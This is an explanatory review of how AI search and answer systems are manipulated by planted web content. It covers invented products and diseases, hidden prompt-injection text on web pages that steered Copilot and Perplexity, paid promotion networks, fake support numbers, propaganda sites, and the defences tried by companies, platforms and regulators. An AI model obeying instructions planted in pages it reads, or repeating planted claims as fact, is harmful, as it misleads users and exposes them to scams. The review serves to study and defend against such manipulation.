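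Newer models do much worse when no honest page gives a direct answer. On the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE*, one false document cut accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), the accuracy of six frontier models also collapsed when a plausible false article came first in the search results. The models could have searched for accurate pages but did little extra searching.

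Some agents are more cautious than others. *DeepStress* (2026) made sources look progressively less trustworthy and found that several open-weight search agents barely changed their answers. One, Search-R1, stayed between 78% and 80% correct throughout and was no more likely to decline to answer. When documents became less reliable in other ways, GPT-based agents tended to decline to answer or to keep searching until they reached their search limit. Either response would hinder an attacker but also leave the user without an answer.

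Luo and colleagues at Peking University compared several ways of promoting a product in 3,520 simulated research runs. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made the attacker's product its top pick. Prompt injection and text written in the usual GEO style almost never succeeded. This does not conflict with the Cornell result, because that attack only had to get its planted name somewhere in the report.

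An indirect method did better. The attacker's pages introduced a made-up measure for comparing products of that kind instead of recommending the attacker's product. That product became the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. An agent uses what it has read to decide what to look for next, so a false standard of comparison can shape the rest of its research.

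## Do live commercial systems repeat planted claims?

The Cornell researchers only simulated their comments, and they could not run the simulation on commercial agents. To learn how ChatGPT or Google's AI answers treat a real post, someone has to publish one and then query the system. Several groups have done this with ordinary AI search, mostly using invented products, concepts and achievements, which do little harm and leave little doubt about where a claim came from. Some researchers told the system which pages to read, so they tested only whether it would repeat a claim it had read. Others published something and waited to see whether the system would find it.

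### Telling the system where to look

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) describes the best-known early test, which dates from 2024. The team put pages for invented cameras on their laboratory's website, then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend a camera from a list of invented and real ones. Copilot recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of cases. When the camera's page also contained hidden text telling Copilot to favour it, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for cameras from established brands.

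Most of these attacks were prompt injections, but praise addressed to the model sometimes worked without any instruction. The pages ranked too low to appear in an ordinary search, so the researchers named their website in the request, which a real shopper would not do.

Another of their experiments worked without this help. The laboratory's website and its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, both ranked in the top five results for a search on the laboratory. In a footnote added to the GitHub page, the researchers told the model that this page was the only reliable source. They then asked for information about the laboratory. Perplexity, running three models, read the page in 23 of 30 attempts and repeated the claim in all 23. Copilot made much the same claim in all five attempts.

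Nestaas and colleagues also planted instructions on one page to promote a different website. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successful cases the answer did not mention the page that contained the instructions, so a user who checked the links would have found nothing wrong. After the researchers reported their results in March 2024, Microsoft changed Bing to block the attacks, so the figures describe an earlier version of Bing.

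Much newer systems still respond to a page's wording, even without hidden instructions. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published six product pages for each of 80 invented brands. The six products had the same specifications and almost the same price, but the researchers had rewritten five of the pages, each with a different GEO method. They gave the links to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok, and asked for a ranking.

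Pages rewritten with a method called CORE came first 76.3% of the time on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with about 17% expected if wording made no difference. CORE repeatedly revises a text based on how models rank it. Its last revisions used rankings from ChatGPT itself, so part of its lead there comes from being tuned on the same system. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of opening the pages, usually ranked CORE's version last or close to last, and most often put the unedited page first.

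### The sites that AI systems cite most

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole route from an ordinary post to an AI answer. To decide where to post, they first checked which sites AI answer systems cite. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten of these systems: ChatGPT, Google's AI, Grok, Perplexity and the Chinese services Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. The questions covered products, software, news and opinions, and about half were in Chinese. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites.

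Each system repeatedly cited a fairly small group of sites. Each system's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations. On average, two systems shared only about a third of their top 20 sites. Some Chinese systems also favoured sites owned by their parent company. Wenxin, which belongs to Baidu, gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from the other systems.

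An attacker therefore has to choose sites with a particular system in mind, but anyone can easily find them by asking the system questions and noting which sites it links to.

Many of these sites also let the public post. Between six and ten of each system's ten most-cited sites did so. This is a count of sites, not pages. Anyone can post on YouTube, for example, but a video that a system cites may come from a broadcaster. The researchers also tested 22 publishing platforms, 15 of which had low or medium barriers for new users. They tried to open three accounts on each platform and post up to 20 harmless items from each account. Eighteen platforms published posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Among the stricter platforms, Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required certification and at least 1,000 followers, and Yahoo accepted articles only from partner media.

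### Posts that the researchers could trace

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on nine sites, with one article on each of three topics per site. The first topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented concept that supposedly protected spacecraft fuel tanks. The second was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The third was an invented ergonomic keyboard.

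Each article contained markers, which were unique, made-up names, report numbers or statistics. Before publishing the articles, the researchers asked all ten systems about the topics. None gave a substantive answer about the invented concept or keyboard, and none produced the markers for the debate. Any marker in a later answer therefore almost certainly came from the articles.

The markers also let the researchers measure uptake separately from citation.

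The nine sites were the ones the systems cited most among those where the researchers could post. Seven were Chinese, and the others were YouTube and Medium. Reddit was not among them, although Google's AI and Grok both cited it more than any other site. The study therefore does not test the Cornell scenario of a comment on a Reddit thread.

### One set of citations, two sets of rates

The researchers asked each system five questions a day about each topic for a week and collected 1,004 responses. Of these, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker.

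The paper also reports much higher rates, counted from the day when a system first cited an article on the topic:

| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Responses counted | Cited an article | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 205 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 85 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 85 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

These are not overall success rates, because they leave out every response from before a system's first citation and every system that never cited the topic at all. The number of citing responses is the same in both sets, and only the total changes:

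$$\frac{176}{1004}=17.5\%,\qquad \frac{129+16+31}{205+85+85}=\frac{176}{375}=46.9\%.$$

The effect is clearest for Yuanbao. It seems to have first cited the invented concept on the last day of the week, when all five of its responses did so. Its rate in the second set is therefore 100%, although it cited an article in only five of about 35 responses over the week. DeepSeek never cited the articles, so it does not lower the second set of rates.

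The higher rates measure only how often a system goes on citing an article once it has found one. The first set measures the chance of meeting a planted claim during that week. Liu and colleagues do not break that set down by topic, but their schedule allowed for 350 responses on each. On that basis, about 37% of responses about the invented concept cited an article, compared with 9% for the product and 5% for the opinion. Markers appeared in about 19% of responses about the concept and roughly 1% for each of the other topics. The true rates are probably slightly higher, because about 50 of the planned responses are missing.

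The systems also differed in what they did with an article after finding it. In responses about the invented concept, counted from the first citation, Doubao cited an article in 85.7% and repeated a marker in 65.7%, while Grok did so in 93.7% and 53.3%. ChatGPT cited an article in 35.0% and repeated a marker in 10.0%, and Google's AI did so in 45.5% and 6.1%. Perplexity cited an article in 37.1% but never repeated a marker. By citations alone, Perplexity would have appeared slightly more vulnerable than ChatGPT.

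### Ten more inventions

Three topics are too few to support a general conclusion, so the researchers repeated the test with ten more, all invented, including a snack shop, a television show, a theme park, a bookstore and a soymilk stall. They published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, the three sites that had worked best in the first test, and asked all ten systems three questions a day for a week.

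Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker. These rates cover the whole week, so they can be compared with the 17.5% and 7.5% from the first test. They are probably higher because every topic was invented and the researchers used only the best sites.

Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one system's answers. An invented photography project was cited most often, in 58.1% of responses. The systems never selected the posts about the tenth topic, a scented storage box, seemingly because they misread or rewrote its name. DeepSeek again cited nothing.

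Markers were almost as common as citations in this test, but less than half as common in the first. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may be because the new markers were facts a user would ask for. The soymilk stall's markers, for instance, included its price and opening hours, which belong in almost any answer about the stall, while a made-up report number is easier to leave out.

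### When no other page answers the question

The invented concept did far better than the opinion, most likely because nothing else on the web described it. A system that searched for the Cactus Gravity Protocol had to either use the planted articles or report that it had found nothing. Many pages discuss the future of junior programmers, so a system can answer that question well without using the planted ones.

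The keyboard complicates this explanation. It was also invented, yet its markers appeared about as rarely as those for the opinion. However, the questions were about which keyboard suited a need, how it compared with others and whether to buy it, and pages about real keyboards could answer much of that. The important factor seems to be whether other pages answer the user's question, rather than whether the claim's subject is new. Liu and colleagues caution that their topics differed in several ways, so they cannot isolate a single cause.

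In an early 2026 experiment, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He recalled in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for the topic, which made it easy to dominate.

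Germain did not report how many times he asked or how often the systems repeated the claim, so his experiment shows that the trick can work but gives no success rate. He repeated the experiment with a second article, about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described several officers by name.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later published an article saying she had won a more recent contest, but the AI system she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. By then his claim had other coverage, including several blog posts and his own article for the BBC. That article said plainly that the record was false, but Germain thinks it helped him anyway because it repeated the claim on a prominent site. Notopoulos may have failed because her false claim had to displace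 his, which had faced no competition. But one failed attempt proves little, and her page may have had other disadvantages.

AI systems have also repeated a planted medical claim, which is more serious than the jokes. In early 2024, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. They described it in two blog posts and two papers on a server that hosts research before peer review. The papers thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real by that April.

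Some of those answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light that did not mention bixonimania. Anyone with sore eyes might therefore encounter the claim by asking about their symptoms, whereas a user must already have heard of the Cactus Gravity Protocol to ask what it is. The report does not establish whether the systems found the papers by searching or had learned from them in training. Search seems more likely, because only a few months passed between publication and the answers.

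### Favoured and unfavoured sites

Germain got AI systems to repeat a planted claim by publishing one article on his own website, but Liu and colleagues found that claims planted on an unknown site may not be repeated at all. They chose five little-visited travel destinations and wrote two articles about each, similar in length and structure but with conflicting details. They published one article on a site that the systems often cited and the other on a site that the systems rarely or never cited.

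In all five pairs, the article on the favoured site appeared in an answer first. The researchers then kept adding articles to the unfavoured sites until one appeared or they gave up. In the best case it took 20 articles. In the worst case, they published 40 on a WordPress blog they ran themselves, and no system cited any of them within a week.

The two results do not contradict each other. Germain is a working journalist, search engines may already have indexed his site, and nobody else had written about his subject. The WordPress articles were about a real place that already had some coverage. The five pairs also differed in topic, timing and site, so they can't show how often posts on a poor site can replace one on a good site.

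Posting more articles on a favoured site increased citations, though with diminishing returns. The researchers invented six products and published a different number of articles about each on Sohu, from 1 to 20. The single article received 24 citations across the ten systems, two articles received 61, and 20 received 128. Differences between the products may explain some of the increase.

Ordinary spam websites do much worse. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, an overlapping team at Fudan (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 cases in which a spam site had reached Google's top 50 results for a search. They ran each search three times on each of nine AI answer systems, which left the spam site out of their citations 99.78% of the time.

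Most of the protection came from the search stage. Spammers often tune a page to one exact phrase, and AI systems tend to reword the query. When the researchers entered the reworded queries into Google, 98.16% no longer returned the spam site. There is less evidence that the systems filtered out spam themselves. ChatGPT cited none of the sites, but in 75.8% of cases it never searched, usually because it did not treat a string of keywords as a question. The tests also used old models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5.

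If a system resists spam sites, that is poor evidence that it will resist planted posts, because a post on a popular platform benefits from the platform's standing with the search engine. Chen and colleagues warn that a preference for well-known domains could expose the systems to malicious comments on reputable sites.

### After the posts are gone

For the first three topics, Liu and colleagues continued their daily questions for 15 days and deleted all 27 articles after day 11. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while citations by ChatGPT and Wenxin built up over three to five days.

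Deleting the articles reduced the citations but did not end them at once. Citations for the opinion had disappeared by the next day, but Doubao cited the deleted articles about the invented concept on all four remaining days. Several other systems also cited deleted articles occasionally. Qwen stopped citing the keyboard articles after they were deleted, but Yuanbao and Doubao cited them even then.

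The likely cause is that search tools keep copies of pages. AI answers may therefore continue to repeat a false post for several days after a forum moderator removes it. The experiment ended on day 15, so it does not show how long the last traces survived.

### A purchase for $14

The researchers wrote and published all of these posts themselves. To test whether someone without the time or skill could buy the same result, they paid a GEO provider $14 for its cheapest option. They posed as scientists seeking more attention for a recent publication, which described an imaging technique that does not exist. As before, the text contained markers, and no AI system or ordinary search engine returned anything on the subject beforehand.

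They paid at 18:16. By 18:44 the provider had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites, four of which the AI systems often cited. The accounts' earlier posts had promoted unrelated businesses. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu in an answer about the technique and repeated some of the markers.

This case involved one provider, one topic and one AI system, so it does not show how often such purchases work. The topic was also as easy as possible to promote, because no other page mentioned it. A client who wanted Doubao to recommend a real keyboard brand over its rivals would face the kind of competition that made the planted keyboard much harder to promote. The purchase does show that $14 and about an hour and a half can be enough to place an invented claim in a commercial system's answer.

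The researchers deleted their own posts within four weeks of each phase of the study. They could not delete the provider's posts, so they asked the provider and the sites to remove them. They reported their findings to all ten AI companies, and six acknowledged the report. The measurements come from March and April 2026, and the companies have since updated their systems, so the exact rates may have changed.

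## Who is already manipulating AI answers, and what has been done about it?

The provider that Liu and colleagues paid $14 is part of a trade that operates openly. Chinese GEO firms advertise that they can make AI answer systems recommend a client, and Tang and colleagues traced articles published by one network of accounts to the AI answers that cite them. Scammers and governments also plant material for these systems, but there is less evidence about how often they succeed.

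### From two articles to 3,755 accounts

Tang and colleagues began by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO provider. Two accounts published them, one on Bilibili, a Chinese video site that also hosts articles, and one on the news platform 360kuai. The researchers inferred the rest of the network, so these are the only articles they know to be paid promotion.

Because a paid article has to name its client, the researchers could look for more accounts by searching for brand names. They collected these names from the titles of the two accounts' other articles and searched for them on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing platform. An account counted as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination: promoting two or more clients, sharing a title about the same client with another account,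 or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Each accepted account could supply more names to search for. The researchers stopped searching a platform when fewer than 15% of the accounts in recent results were new members of the network.

This produced 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts and 466,357 paid articles to analyse.

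Only 11% of these articles have an identified client's name in the title, so calling all of them paid promotion involves some guesswork. For the others, the researchers relied on the title's format, a program trained on a language model's labels, or the account's history. A human judge agreed with the labels for 89% of a sample of 153 articles.

The rule for accepting accounts is also less reliable than its headline figure makes it look. A human judge checked 72 Bilibili accounts and found that 92.3% of those the rule accepted belonged to the network. But 65 of the 72 belonged to it, so accepting every account would have been right 90.3% of the time. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. The search probably also missed many real members, including about a third of those it could have reached on Bilibili.

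There is better evidence that the accounts coordinate. For the typical client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account posted about the client, another account did too. When the researchers shifted each account's posting dates by a random amount, which preserves its own posting pattern but breaks any link with the others, the figure fell to 29.4%. Pairs of accounts also copied each other's titles across platforms, typically within 32 minutes. This evidence doesn't identify who runs the accounts, and several agencies that share clients might produce a similar pattern.

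Most of the promotion is for ordinary goods and services, unlike older Chinese search spam, which mostly advertised things like gambling and counterfeit goods. Of the articles for lesser-known clients, 17% promote health products and 14% promote financial services, so some of the advice could be harmful.

These accounts have very few followers (the median on Bilibili is nine), so any readers must find the articles through search engines and AI systems. The articles' format changed as Chinese AI systems began to search the web. Ranked lists and similar buying advice, with titles worded like a shopper's question, rose from 16% of paid articles from the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Most of the increase came from new accounts.

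### How often AI systems cite the network

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues asked nine AI answer systems for recommendations in nine product and service categories that the network's articles target, such as road bikes and liver pills. They could open 1,580 of the distinct pages that the answers cited, and used three rules to decide which of these came from the network.

The strict rule counts a page only if a network account wrote it, which gives 4.5%. The extended rule adds pages whose titles closely match a network article about the same client, or whose bylines name a network account. It catches copies on other websites and gives 7.2%. The broad rule also adds any page that names the client, including genuine reviews and news, and gives 20%. (Removing genuine news outlets and mistaken matches lowers the first two figures to 3.9% and 5.8%.)

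The table shows each system's results in percent. The last two columns come from a separate test of whether answers named the network's clients.

| System | Pages from network, strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming client | Answers naming category leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18 | 22 | 38 | 46 | 76 |
| Metaso | 5 | 8 | 25 | not scored | not scored |
| Gemini | 2 | 4 | 18 | 64 | 79 |
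| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 16 | 43 | 62 |
| Yuanbao | 0 | 2 | 15 | 38 | 67 |
| 360 AI Search | 1 | 7 | 15 | 74 | 64 |
| Google AI Mode | 0 | 5 | 13 | 57 | 62 |
| Google AI Overviews | 2 | 3 | 13 | 59 | 71 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 2 | 5 | 36 | 64 |

According to the paper's introduction, all nine systems cite the network's articles, but for ChatGPT that claim depends entirely on the broad rule. ChatGPT's 16% may consist of independent pages that happen to mention a client.

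An article's chance of being cited seems to depend heavily on whether the company behind the AI system also owns the platform. The clearest case is Baidu's Wenxin, where Liu and colleagues found that 27% of citations went to Baidu's own platform, Baijiahao. Of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had written for the clients in this test, 13 were cited by at least one system, compared with 4 of 391 on Bilibili.

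### Did the articles cause the recommendations?

To test whether AI systems would name the network's clients, Tang and colleagues chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked one question about each client's category. Before collecting any answers, they also picked a leading brand outside the network for comparison. The eight systems with enough answers to score named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the leading brand in 68%.

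Fourteen questions is a small sample, and the results varied greatly between them. In five categories, 79% to 100% of answers named the client, while in four others no more than 17% did. Once the researchers accounted for this variation, the gap between clients and leading brands was not statistically significant.

Clients who published more did not get named more often. This held for the 14 clients and for another 40, whom the researchers chose to cover a wide range of publishing volumes. Liu and colleagues' invented products did gain citations as the number of articles grew, but these had no other coverage. A real brand may already have plenty, so a few hundred more articles might add little. The least-known brands may also be buying the most articles, which would hide any benefit.

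Answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. An effective campaign would produce this gap, but so would ordinary popularity, because a well-known brand appears in both search results and answers without paying anyone. To separate the two, researchers would need to record answers before a campaign began, or publish the articles only for randomly chosen brands.

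In one campaign, 188 accounts have published 1,185 articles naming one bicycle brand since June 2024, and many of the articles rank it as the "king" above four "queens". Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. In one of them, it cited a page by a network account and a PCauto article that shared a 2,630-character passage with that page. The researchers could not tell which had copied the other. Google's AI Overviews handled the claim better. It named an established rival as king and attributed the client brand's title to commercial promotion.

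Official records can counter this kind of promotion. The researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, and 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles in its defence. But when they asked for a good GEO provider, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertises through the network.

The results for Western systems come from fairly old models. The researchers tested ChatGPT through an API with versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini with version 2.5 Flash. They ran every test from the United States, so they could not test Doubao, which blocks access from outside mainland China.

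### Fake support numbers

Companies that buy articles want AI answers to recommend them, but a scammer may only need an answer to include a phone number. Scammers have planted fake customer-service numbers in Google's search results for years. Gizmodo describes research by the security company Aurascape on how such numbers also get into Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that when researchers asked Perplexity for the official reservations number of the airline Emirates, it gave them the number of a scam call centre. Google's AI Overview also gave fake numbers, with instructions for booking a flight. Scammers had hacked or manipulated all ten sources it cited, some of which were apparently government and university websites.

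This is a clear case of source poisoning, and the ten sources may have made the number look more reliable to both the model and the user. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could outweigh a model's preference for a more credible source. In this case the attackers benefited from both repetition and official-looking websites.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, have followed such campaigns on a larger scale and detected active attacks on 374 brands, including airlines, travel sites and banks. The scammers post phone numbers on government, academic and social media sites, and add emojis and unusual characters so that filters miss them. People who call reach a professional-sounding call centre that will change a flight, for example, but charges far more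 than the official fee.

The figure of 374 counts the brands that scammers target, not how often AI systems give out fake numbers or how many people call them. Published cases show that some people have called such numbers. Gizbot's *Scammers Are Gaming Google’s AI Overviews With Fake Support Numbers* describes how Alex Rivlin, who wanted a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise, called a number from Google's AI summary and gave his card details. He noticed the bogus charges in time. Another person lost more than $3,400 after calling a number that Google displayed for the Indian delivery company Swiggy, according to Particle News. Swiggy has no genuine support number because it offers support only by chat.

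### Fake shops

A fake shop can appear in an answer even if nobody designed it to fool an AI system. The search may return a bad website, or the model may make up an address. Tests of shopping advice usually count these cases together with deliberate manipulation, so their results are not rates of poisoning.

Podqi, which sells brand protection and so has a commercial interest in the problem, ran the largest recent test. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

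Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that the overall rate was about 9% of 6,795 answers. Multiplying this by the 57% suggests that about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. But Podqi wrote the questions itself, so real shoppers may encounter such sites more or less often.

Podqi counted as "risky" sites that impersonated a brand, sites that appeared to sell counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses, which a scammer could later take over. The systems sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Questions about regional shops and international shipping led to risky addresses in 16% of answers, and smaller brands did worse than famous ones. Both results could arise without an attacker, because a search will find little about a small brand with no shop in a given country. They would also help an attacker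 choose a target.

The security company Netcraft used a narrower definition. It asked AI search tools questions such as how to log in to a brand's online account, and counted links to sites that attackers controlled. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that malicious links appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers and made up 0.28% of all links. Even these sites may have been ordinary phishing pages that a search happened to return.

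The scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of real retailers' websites among ChatGPT's shopping results. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) names Russell & Bromley and Dunelm among the retailers. Shah (2026) explains in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* that these sites steal payment details. Ask Silver suggests only that someone might have poisoned the model deliberately. A search engine would be likely to return a convincing copy of a shop anyway, because the copy contains the brand's name, products and descriptions.

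### Propaganda or a lack of better sources?

Governments have also been accused of publishing text for AI systems to pick up. The best-known case is Pravda, a network of websites that spreads pro-Russian claims. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, first identified it in 2024 and found that TigerWeb, a company in Crimea, had helped set it up.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. In one example described by The Daily Declaration (2025), it asked whether Donald Trump had ordered the closure of a US base in Alexandroupolis, Greece. A chatbot correctly answered that he had not, but cited three Pravda articles containing the false claim. That answer would count as a success for the network if researchers measured citations rather than false statements.

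An earlier NewsGuard audit directly measured how often chatbots repeated false stories from 167 websites that posed as local news outlets. The websites were part of an operation by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. NewsGuard put 57 prompts to ten chatbots, and about a third of the responses repeated the false stories, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). Dougan's operation is separate from Pravda, so that rate doesn't measure how often chatbots repeated Pravda's claims.

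Maxim Alyukov and three co-authors attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to gaps in the available information, which researchers call data voids, rather than to manipulation. On this view, a chatbot cites a Pravda page because few better pages address the question. Their article, which Tang and colleagues cite, appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in 2025.

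NewsGuard's method is likely to run into these gaps because NewsGuard asks chatbots about known falsehoods, often in terms that only the people spreading them have used. Few reliable outlets would have reason to write about the closure of a base that does not exist, so a search for it may return little besides the false claim. Most people never ask such questions. The audits therefore measure how chatbots handle a false claim once someone asks about it, not how often users encounter propaganda.

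But manipulators can exploit a data void, and they can create one by inventing an event, because no honest publisher can have covered it yet. Liu and colleagues did this with their spacecraft concept. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) likewise describes propaganda that exploits gaps in online information. The disagreement is about how much a network gains by publishing huge numbers of pages. If chatbots cite the network only when nothing better exists, publishing more pages on well-covered subjects should achieve little, and a quick fact-check might do more good than removing thousands of articles.

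To settle this, researchers could ask AI systems the same questions about a network's false claims before and after reliable pages about those claims appear. A drop in citations of the network would support the data-void explanation. If the citations continued, the number of propaganda pages or their place in the search results would probably matter more.

The newest audit is more encouraging. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that in August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots mostly pushed back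 against the false claims. The AI summaries above ordinary search results did so less often, but still more than half the time.

Chatbots may have improved since 2024, but the two audits used different systems and claims, so they do not measure the change. The attack on the monastery was also major news, with many accurate reports for a chatbot to find, which made it an easier test than a fabricated story from a fake local newspaper.

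Israel's government, like Russia's, has reportedly tried to manipulate AI answers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a supposed American think tank that published a hundred reports in nine days, totalling more than half a million words, with no named authors. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy research group, an advertising firm built the site and received nearly $1 million from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The aim was reportedly to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. These details show funding and intent, but they don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

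Cleveland-Stout worries that such text will enter training data, where users cannot check its source. Training data is a separate route from search. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, training the models as assistants removed most of the effect of planted text.

### What companies and platforms have done

By May 2026 Google's spam policies explicitly covered attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. The change followed the BBC's investigation using an invented hot-dog champion, which also found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google called the new wording a clarification of rules it already enforced. If so, the wording gives Google a clearer basis for penalising a website but no new way to find manipulation. It may also do little about manipulative comments on someone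 else's forum, since penalising the whole site would punish thousands of honest users.

Google and OpenAI have been less receptive to reports about individual scams, according to the researchers who filed the reports. Globes reports that when Lasker and colleagues told Google about the fake support numbers, Google classed misleading AI answers as outside the scope of its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because the model's responses vary from one query to the next. Chen and Koudas also found this variation, but a company can still ask the model the same question a hundred times and count how often a scam number appears.

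Google told the Washington Post that it had acted on the numbers people reported and was working on improvements, according to Particle News. In Podqi's test, the share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds in September. Antipov notes that Google and OpenAI told reporters they were improving their protection against deceptive sites. Nothing links the fall in risky answers to a particular change, however.

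Forum moderators have mostly had to act on their own. A blanket ban, such as the one on new peptide posts in Reddit's r/biohackers, stops honest discussion as well as advertising. Deleting individual posts is more precise but may come too late. Lasker and colleagues found that copies on sites such as archive.org kept feeding scam numbers to AI systems after the original posts were gone. Some systems also kept citing Liu and colleagues' articles after they were deleted.

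Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms screen accounts instead of single articles. One article that praises a liver pill looks ordinary, but an account is much easier to recognise when it has three followers and has praised the products of 44 clients, as one in the network has. Platforms can see such patterns without judging whether each claim is true. However, the researchers' own rule accepted most of the ordinary accounts in its small test, so a platform would need a stricter rule before banning anybody.

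### China's campaign and the network's new titles

China has taken the most direct official action against paid GEO. On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme showed that a GEO service had, within days, got major AI systems to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind. Three days later, the newspaper Securities Times described providers that charged to distribute articles to a dozen platforms, under a headline about poisoning an AI model for 9.9 yuan (a little over a dollar).

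The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI on April 30. It published bulletins on July 6 and September 2, and in the second it named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. The regulator could act without a new law because China's Advertising Law already requires advertisements to be identifiable. A 2024 enforcement guide applies this requirement to online articles that promote products without a label, so an unlabelled paid article can break the rules even if it is entirely accurate.

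These measures have targeted individual providers and articles. Tang and colleagues argue that regulators should instead pursue the agencies and the groups of accounts they use, since nearly 200 accounts may publish for one client. After the broadcast, the titles of the network's paid articles changed, but the number of accounts publishing them each month did not fall, which supports this argument.

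The programme had used ranked lists as its main example. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, titles that announced a ranking fell from 50% of paid articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Among 135 accounts with enough articles to compare before and after the broadcast, 60% used fewer rankings, although the median account changed little.

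The bicycle brand's campaign changed later and more abruptly. From March to August, 87 of its 118 articles were still rankings. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 articles took other forms. Many were written as corrections, describing rankings or AI answers as misleading and then giving the brand's "real" standing. Most of the accounts behind the new titles had published rankings for the same brand in August.

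The switch came at about the same time as the regulator's September bulletin, but the researchers cannot show that the bulletin caused it. Clients may have started asking for a different kind of article. A filter that looked only for ranked lists would have missed most of the new articles. When the researchers questioned the nine AI systems that October, seven months after the broadcast, 18% of the pages Wenxin cited still came from the network's accounts.

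## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Platforms and regulators can remove manipulative pages, but the companies that run AI answer systems must deal with those that remain. They can exclude some websites, check each page before the model reads it, limit how much one page can influence the answer, or check the answer afterwards. Each approach has drawbacks, usually extra computing or the loss of legitimate material.

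### Blocking public forums

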